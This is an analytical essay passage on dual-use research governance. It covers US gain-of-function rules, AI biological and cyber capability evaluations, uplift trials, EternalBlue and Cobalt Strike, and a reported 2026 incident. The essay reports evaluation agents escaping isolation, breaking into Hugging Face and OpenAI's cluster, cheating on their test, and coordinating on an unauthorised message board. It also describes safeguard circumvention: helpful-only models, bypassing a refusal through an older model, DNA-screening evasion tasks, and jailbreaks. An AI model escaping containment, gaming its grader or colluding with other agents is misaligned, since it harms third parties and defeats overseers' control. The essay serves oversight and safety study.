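Applicants must also submit a plan for reducing the risk. The document's definition of this plan says that it is not a way to allow dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Read literally, that contradicts a table in the same document, which permits potentially dangerous research after review. The contradiction is probably a drafting mistake, but universities have reason to take the wording seriously. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the prohibited definition must stop and report it within 24 hours, and the institution can lose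 its federal life-science funding for up to five years if the problem is not recognised.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes the result as "a single, clear standard". In a more cautious analysis on Mondaq, a law firm advises institutions that they will need defensible procedures for distinguishing a substantial risk from a mere potential.

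### Biodefence and computer design

The 2026 policy is nearly the reverse of the Biological Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion. It restricts experiments mostly based on what they might produce, not why they are done, so a vaccine researcher and a weapon builder who do the same work face the same test. Nobody has to guess whether the scientists are sincere, but the rule can also prohibit an experiment that everyone agrees is defensive.

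The Pentagon's plan to copy the Russian anthrax strain would be hard to judge under the policy. Making a strain that might defeat a vaccine fits the list of outcomes, but the policy expressly does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures against biological weapons. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm, so a defensive purpose counts in favour of the research but is not enough to justify it on its own.

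The policy has no general exemption for biodefence and no separate rule for classified work. It covers universities, federal agencies' own laboratories and contractor-run government laboratories. Defence and intelligence agencies can share information with the review body, and agency heads can request a review within 30 days for research that is "critical to national security". This option seems to speed up the decision rather than permit prohibited work, but officials could have made that clearer.

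The review body must publish its recommendations each year, leaving out anything that could compromise national security. Having one body review projects from every agency would partly address Tucker's complaint that each agency judged its own compliance with the treaty. But outsiders would still be unable to tell whether the body had approved a secret project, or whether an agency had ever submitted one for review.

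The White House's high-risk life sciences policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply if scientists then propose to make or modify an agent that meets one of the definitions. The White House will also set up a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding for biology that uses AI.

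There is a good reason to restrict laboratory work but not computational design. A computer design cannot infect a technician or escape from a laboratory, and a ban on dangerous designs might stop much vaccine and drug research. But this approach protects against accidents much better than against misuse, because a published design could still show that something is possible and narrow an attacker's search. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. The policy would not have stopped Urbina's exercise either, because it was computational and mostly concerned synthetic chemicals.

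Oversight of publication remains largely voluntary. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for potentially dangerous work, and authors must describe their precautions only if a journal asks. The policy therefore relies on preventing the experiment. That would have been enough for the ferret studies, because NIH funded both, but not for a laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy only encourages such laboratories to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all such research.

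### Reactions and guidance so far

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the policy and said it now prohibited experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as reviving the 1918 flu virus. He quoted NIH director Jay Bhattacharya, who found it shocking that scientific leaders had promoted such experiments as a way to reduce pandemic risk. Bhattacharya compared the new rules to Enrico Fermi's care, writing that Fermi started the first nuclear chain reaction only after calculating that there was no chance of blowing up Chicago.

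The comparison makes the policy look better than it is. Biologists can rarely calculate the chance that a modified virus will cause a pandemic. The policy requires a judgement about whether that risk is substantial, not proof that it is zero, and experts have disagreed on that judgement since 2011.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the research broadly and that shutting it down would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson called the society's complaint nonsense because the Fink report had already identified the categories. But that report proposed reviewing those experiments,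 which does not settle whether the government should stop funding them.

The society's argument also has a gap, since some of the research it wants to protect may pass the new review. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His reading seems the fairest, because the rules leave their central threshold undefined.

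Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was intended to discourage infectious disease research. Wain-Hobson asked why NIH would want to discourage research it funds. NIH may not want to, but a scientist who faces a five-year penalty for misjudging a vague boundary has good reason to choose another subject.

NIH said in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already flagged would remain paused until it set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, but its introduction allows 180 days for the guidance.

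The 120 days ended on 17 November 2026. That day, the law firm Jones Day (2026) published a summary of the policy that mentions no agency guidance under it. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, NIH had proposed a general laboratory safety policy in August and issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA on 13 November. Neither specifies how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

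## What biological capability evaluations produce

The American policy of 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research, so it does not stop an AI company from asking its own model for help with experiments that the government would refuse to fund. Companies do this in their capability evaluations.

Automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials all follow much the same steps. Evaluators decide which attackers to worry about, set tasks, try to get the model's best performance, compare it with what people can do, grade the results and decide on safeguards. In doing so, they accumulate material that could help an attacker.

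### Describing the attacker

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI and what that person would have to do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing software, covers two threats: people with low or moderate skill making chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, and highly skilled people making biological weapons of high impact. In his master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. He suggests describing attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge, money and time.

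Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, were much more specific. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they asked 527 people without specialist training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The researchers gave each person about a page on a fictional attacker's life and motives, along with a target, a weapon material and a budget.

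A threat model this detailed includes realistic scenarios and a list of the steps an attacker would have to complete. A state weapons programme would learn little from it, but a beginner could avoid the work of choosing a weapon and a target. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the general steps and keeping the scenarios private. Gupta and colleagues hid the AI model's identity from participants, but their published appendix names the weapon material in each scenario. The choices would probably not surprise specialists, but readers didn't need to know them to follow the results.

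### Questions and answer keys

Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virology experiments. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in 2025 with contributions from 57 virologists. The best model at the time outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities.

A newer version from July 2026 has 279 questions. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this version excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether someone could carry out a misuse from start to finish. A high score therefore shows that a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and turn the result into a weapon, none of which the test measures.

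A good test question has an answer that specialists know from experience and beginners can't easily look up, so the answer key contains some of the practical knowledge that beginners lack. A stolen copy of the virology test would mostly help with ordinary laboratory work, which an attacker also has to do.

Other question sets are more hazardous, and Meta sorts its biology tests by level of hazard. Some are public. One private set measures dual-use capabilities and includes the Virology Capabilities Test. Another, which Meta labels high-risk, covers work that corresponds directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate surrogates for them. Meta publishes the names of the tests and the models' scores, so readers can compare its model with others without seeing the private questions.

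Secrecy also keeps the tests useful. The uplift trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included two public tests, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of the tests early. AI models can also memorise published questions during training. But when a company keeps a test private, outsiders can't check whether the questions are hazardous, or even whether they are any good.

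### Getting the model's best performance

Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Meta tried to avoid this by using the settings each model's developer recommended, allowing very long answers, and testing several sets of general instructions. It then reported the best result in each area.

Refusals are a harder problem, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Evaluators sometimes turn off the automated filters around a model, or test a version that its developer has trained not to refuse. Gupta and colleagues say that Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3 alongside the normal one in a 2024 trial.

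Biological capability evaluations produce transcripts of the model's most useful answers, notes on how evaluators obtained them, and sometimes a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. This version is the most dangerous of the three because, unlike a transcript, it can answer new questions and correct a user's mistakes. An employee with access could misuse it, or an outsider could steal it. To reduce these risks, a company can keep it on its own computers, limit who may use it, and record what they ask.

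None of this helps with an open-weight model, because users can download the model and retrain it to remove its refusals. Meta released the Code World Model with open weights but did not test what would happen if someone retrained it for harm. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore such retraining in future evaluations. The assumption seems too optimistic, since one expert could retrain the model and share the result with people who lack that skill.

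The notes on elicitation may be valuable too. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, while novices with models scored 25 percent. The novices evidently did not know how to get the best from the models, and evaluators' notes on how to do so might have closed some of the gap.

### Comparing models with experts

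A model's score means little unless readers know how people do on the same task. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) compared eight models with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. Most of the research team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. They tested the models as agents, which could run software and, on most tasks, search the web.

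The three tasks were to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, to get a DNA order past suppliers' screening for dangerous sequences, and to program a laboratory robot. The biologists had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. Each model attempted each task ten times, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

| Task | Biologists' average score | Range of models' average scores | Refusals |
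|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 70–100% | Three models refused more than half the time |
| Getting past order screening | 22% | 39–78% | Three models refused every time, and a fourth more than 90% of the time |
| Programming a robot | 20% | 51–100% | Only one model refused at all |

Liu and colleagues write that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. That can only be true of the tasks each model answered, because the scores exclude refusals, and four of the eight models have no score on the screening task. Those four models' refusals are good for safety, but evaluators still don't know what the models could have done.

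The comparison probably also understates the biologists' ability. The researchers acknowledge that an expert would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand, but this test required writing code. Some of the biologists' mistakes were programming errors. The result is good evidence that models write biological software better than these biologists did, but much weaker evidence that the models understand biology better.

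The team also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. A model wrote instructions for the robot to join pieces of harmless DNA, and a person ran them and reported any error messages. The model corrected its mistakes, and the robot joined the DNA in all three experiments. But joining DNA is a routine step, and ABC-Bench does not cover all the other steps between a dangerous sequence and a usable weapon.

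The benchmark produces tasks, answers and an automatic grader. The grader may be more useful to an attacker than any single answer, since someone with a copy could revise an attempt until it passed. Liu and colleagues favour automatic grading because it is objective and fast, but those same properties would make the grader convenient for an attacker.

### Novices at a computer

Some researchers test novices directly, because a strong model does not necessarily make its user capable. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some with the internet alone and others with several AI models as well.

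Novices' accuracy more than tripled with models, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is a ratio of odds, which is larger here than the ratio of accuracies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with models, while experts without models scored 22 percent.

The comparison with experts may not be fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. The novices' improvement is still large, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was a virus design set for which the researchers had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source.

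Zhang and colleagues also write that 89.6 percent of participants with models reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information despite safeguards. The detailed results show only that these participants did not indicate any difficulty. The figure would therefore also include anyone who never met a refusal, or who met one and did not mention it.

These trials record how people learned as well as what they were told. The researchers collected participants' notes, confidence ratings and answers at regular intervals, and the testing platform tracked every use of a model. A log that shows a novice getting stuck and then recovering could help an attacker more than the final answer. The public version contains only combined results.

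### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models' safety classifiers were turned off.

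The five tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed, participants had to complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

This is not strong evidence that the models were useless. The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

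Results on the smaller steps suggest that models helped modestly. Of the participants with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without. Participants with models were also more likely to reach each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the data, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

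The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA pieces and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. An attack would be harder than the trial in some ways, because Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials. They caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

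Each task in the trial used harmless and mostly unrelated materials, so the successful steps did not add up to a procedure for making a dangerous virus. Project Bacchus also used a surrogate, but it produced a complete working plant. The trial's participants did learn some laboratory skills, but biology students learn the same skills every year.

The team also recorded participants' conversations with the models and their internet searches. It published the trial plan and analysis code, but its public data do not include transcripts. An advisory board of outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. The board also included a representative from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

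### Grading attack plans

Some evaluators ask people to plan a whole attack and then ask experts whether it would work. In 2024, RAND researchers randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with or without an AI model, and experts graded the plans for viability. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 64 percent of the time.

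Fifteen teams were probably too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The method still matters because the test is designed to produce offensive planning material.

Gupta and colleagues used the method on a much larger scale. Some participants planned with only public tools, some had a model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. This let the researchers distinguish the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. In biology alone, the groups would have produced 184 plans, counting the revisions. The organisers also had to write a sample plan to show participants how much detail to include.

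At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. They rated the steps separately and estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. Such scores make a collection of attack plans more dangerous, because anyone who steals it can see which plans to take seriously.

As a precaution, the researchers told the experts not to supply missing details or explain what was wrong. Someone who stole a graded plan would therefore learn from the scores which steps to concentrate on, but not how to fix them. The study also produced 6,829 conversations with the model across all four types of weapon. The paper summarizes the scores and prints none of the plans.

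The model did not provide material uplift in biology, which the study defined as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the scale, both for writing plans and for revising them. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19 percent of the biology cases, so good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans.

The experts' estimates of success also varied a lot. Those who judged the science put the average chance of mass casualties from a model-assisted biological plan at 2.6 percent, while those who judged the operational side put it at 19.6 percent. The study's rule was to use the lower estimate, which fell below its 4 percent threshold. Using the higher estimate would have put the plans over the threshold, though it would not have changed the finding on uplift. The result can therefore depend heavily on which experts a company believes,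 and no one can check either estimate by carrying out the plans.

### Deciding on safeguards

Many AI companies have published policies promising certain precautions, such as restricting access to a model or not releasing it, if the model crosses a threshold in testing. Deciding on these precautions turns the material described earlier into protection for the public, provided the company acts on the decision.

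Amazon did act on its results when tests before release found that its model gave material uplift for radiological, rather than biological, weapons. Gupta and colleagues report that the company then added training examples aimed at the kinds of help the model had given and updated its content filters. In a second round of tests, the model stayed below the thresholds. The evaluation produced dangerous material, but it also led to these changes before the public could use the model.

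Meta decided to release the Code World Model after comparing it with three other open-weight models. The model did no better than the others on the biology tests overall, so the company concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. This is a reasonable judgement about one extra model, since an attacker could already download the others. But a dangerous model would also pass this comparison if the other models were equally dangerous.

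It is also harder to establish that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Companies respond to such uncertainty with tougher tests and stronger elicitation, which are likely to produce more hazardous by-products.

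### What researchers publish and withhold

Even a paper without instructions can create an attention hazard by telling readers that AI models can help with a dangerous task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in publishing their finding that models help novices. They argue that hiding it would have prevented governments and companies from preparing, and say they left out any detail that could help someone misuse biology. Their approach seems right, since the main hazard is the general finding, which companies had already been warning about in public.

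ABC-Bench is a harder case because one of its tasks is to get around a safeguard. Liu and colleagues describe that task in their paper but withhold the prompt, which they wrote to conceal its purpose from the models. They acknowledge the attention hazard but judge that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh it. AI companies already use the benchmark before releasing models.

Withholding the prompt protects the test and keeps people from copying a ready-made request. It does less to reduce the attention hazard, because readers still learn what the task was and that some models did fairly well at it. The researchers also defend publication on the grounds that their tasks test capabilities already documented in public. But elsewhere in the paper they attribute the models' weaker scores on this task to the lack of a published method, so that defense works for the other two tasks but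 not for this one.

The researchers make a similar division in their recommendations. They suggest that developers deny all users help with evading the screening and offer the other two capabilities in tiers. This would be a form of *managed access*, which means releasing sensitive data, tools or models only to vetted users under stated conditions.

### The transcripts of April 2026

Researchers can decide what to leave out of their own papers, but AI companies hire outside experts who may disagree with the companies about what the public should know. In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reported that some of these experts had shared more than a dozen conversations with chatbots. Some came from private tests before a model's release, and others were with publicly available models.

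David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased model for an AI company and was alarmed by its answers. He described the tests to The New York Times but asked it not to print the name of the pathogen or other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. He declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

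Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared several of his own conversations and withheld others he considered too dangerous. He and other scientists worried that news coverage could guide an attacker, but they hoped public scrutiny would lead companies to improve their products. Esvelt argued that companies can't fix problems that no expert has warned them about. He wanted them to restrict more biological information to approved users.

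The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its own experts had judged Esvelt's chats with an earlier version of Gemini to be harmless and based on public information. It said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. But the newspaper cited a recent report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading models at refusing high-risk biological questions.

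Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible text was very different from what someone would need to act. She said the company had chosen to refuse too many biological questions rather than too few. But when reporters asked Claude about one agricultural threat, it refused and suggested switching to an older version. The older version answered. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

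Other critics doubted that chatbots add much, since the information is already online and making a virus takes years of practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was sceptical that an amateur could make one but worried about experienced users. His view is close to Kuhn's and fits the laboratory trial, which tested only novices. Neither the trial nor the companies' replies provide much evidence about how far a model could help a trained biologist.

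The transcripts can't be used to determine how much risk the models add. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and nobody compared the answers with what the same person could have found without a chatbot. Many of the questions also came from experts, who know what to ask. The transcripts do show that the models answered requests that several specialists thought they should refuse, and a company can act on that without an estimate of uplift.

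The newspaper was right to withhold the pathogen's name and the full transcripts. It was less cautious with the other conversations, and printed short descriptions of several. These made the article more convincing, but they also gave a very large audience ideas that had been in a few scientists' files. The newspaper could probably have made its case with fewer descriptions, because readers did not need to know each idea to understand the specialists' reactions and the companies' replies.

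Relman's case is harder to resolve. The company knows what its model said and whether the new safeguards work, and Relman knows enough to doubt those safeguards. The confidentiality agreement keeps dangerous details secret, but it also hides the company's name, so nobody else can ask the company what it changed.

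## Cyber attack tools and evaluations built for defenders

Attacking computer systems to protect them is an ordinary job. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and many also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. A security researcher who finds a way into a web browser normally reports it to the browser's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes the details under her own name, whereas a biologist who finds a way around a vaccine may hesitate to publish it.

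The defensive justification is stronger for cyber attack tools than for pathogens. A software company can't fix a flaw until somebody finds it, but once it has written a fix, it can send copies to millions of computers within days at almost no cost. A new vaccine usually takes years to develop, and then someone has to give every dose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had models spend two weeks searching a test version of its own research platform for the kind of security mistakes an intruder would look for, and it fixed several real ones.

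A fix for a software flaw protects only the computers whose owners install it. Some people who find flaws keep them secret or sell them, so the software's maker never gets the chance to fix them. A program that helps a security tester break into a network will also work just as well for an attacker.

### EternalBlue and the decision to disclose

The US National Security Agency (NSA) helps protect American systems and also spies on foreign ones. When its staff find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, they can report it so that it gets fixed or keep it secret for use in spying. The US government has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since about 2010. Agencies weigh the intelligence that a flaw could provide against the damage it could do if someone else found it. The government has reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023,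 but not how many it kept.

Officials who want to keep a flaw secret can argue that intelligence protects people too, and that nobody else may find the flaw for years. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. A RAND study of more than 200 zero-days estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who used public records of software flaws, put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent. If these rates stay constant, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25 percent by RAND's estimate and 56 to 67 percent by the other estimate.

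The NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. Somebody obtained the program itself, a kind of loss that neither estimate covers, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft.

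On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws, and an earlier warning would probably have helped. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, Windows XP users would have received a fix through normal updates, because Microsoft supported XP until 2014. But most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available for 59 days. Six weeks after WannaCry, when the flaw was widely known, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, an even more expensive attack.

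So disclosure would have reduced the harm but not prevented all of it. The theft is a more serious problem for the defensive justification. An agency that considers only whether outsiders will find the same flaw ignores the risk that they will steal its attack program. A stolen program is worse than a rediscovered flaw because the agency's engineers have already made it reliable.

### Testing tools that criminals reuse

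Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that Raphael Mudge released in 2012, imitates an intruder inside a network so that a company's security staff can practise finding one. Its sellers vetted their customers, but criminals made illegal copies, and ransomware gangs came to rely on them. In April 2023 Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group won a US court order against servers running those copies. The three organisations linked the copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Fortra reported in 2025 that it was observing 80 percent fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier.

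Supporters of such tools argue that serious criminals would write their own anyway, and that defenders can recognise a well-known tool more easily than a custom one. They also say that managers often ignore a security warning until somebody demonstrates the attack. These are good arguments for having the tools but weaker ones for letting anyone download them. The fall in illegal copies of Cobalt Strike suggests that a tool's owner can reduce misuse by persistently acting against it, though by then criminals had been using the tool for years.

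AI has made the tools more capable. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents to carry out much of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated working this way, from state services to lone individuals. It also noted that anyone can download offensive agent frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same functionality. PentAGI's developers present it as a tool for penetration testing. It spares attackers work that used to require a skilled team, though its availability doesn't show how many prefer it to building their own.

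Other attackers in Anthropic's cases clearly reused defenders' resources. One French-speaking criminal took a program that companies use to check their own code for security lapses and ran it on 1.8 million Android apps. Another claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

Anthropic also describes a group, apparently linked to Russian espionage, that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to recognise it. Recognising known malware is less useful if an attacker can change it within hours, but fixing a flaw still stops every attack that depends on that flaw. AI may therefore make defenders rely more on finding and fixing flaws, the part of their work that most resembles attack.

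### How evaluators test AI models for cyber attack

Cyber evaluators can test AI models more fully than evaluators of biological uplift can, because they can build a simulated target and let the model attack it. A biology evaluator can ask a model for an attack plan but cannot carry it out.

The simplest tests are isolated tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides text in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, to track the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of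 eight months.

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute could barely measure them because they solved almost all of its longest tasks, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so estimates for the strongest models depend on very few examples.

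A *cyber range* is a more realistic test where the model attacks a simulated network of several computers. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

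GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system which no earlier model had completed.

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between scores of 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time. The models were still making progress when they reached AISI's computing limit, so the scores probably understate what an attacker with more computing power could achieve.

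The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but not necessarily well-defended ones. The restriction to weakly defended networks isn't very reassuring, since WannaCry's victims included many organisations that had not installed an update released two months earlier.

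As in biology, evaluators often test models with the filters off, and developers let AISI do this in its cyber tests. AISI tests the safeguards separately. Its staff recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot with the safeguards on, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI shares such findings with the companies but has no power to make them act.

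Irregular, a private company that tests models for leading AI developers, has published newer results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One of its test suites uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
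| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty labels are doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The labels were Irregular's predictions, and they evidently did not match how hard the challenges were for these models. The zero in the last row is still informative, and is consistent with Irregular's judgement that Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets.

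Because the test used real software, Astra found real zero-days, including flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and a modern mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to those responsible for the products and has withheld the technical details. The test's records contain attacks that will work on other people's computers until fixes are released and users install them. Those fixes will make the computers safer, and few biological evaluations offer such a direct benefit.

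### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cyber evaluations to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for its messaging system. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

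The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

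OpenAI identifies four causes in the models' behaviour: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It also accepts that its precautions were inadequate. It had not applied the safeguards it uses with customers, and its system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The version of that system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

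Staff had also noticed warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

After the incident, OpenAI paused one type of training for models it planned to release, and began isolating its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

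OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate. They published 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in at Hugging Face but not the warnings in May or most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI later found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. This is good evidence that removing safeguards contributed to the harm. But an evaluator who kept every safeguard would not measure the most a model can do. Monitoring avoids this problem because staff can watch a model and stop it without making it less capable. OpenAI's failure to monitor these tests is therefore harder to excuse than its decision to relax the other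 safeguards.

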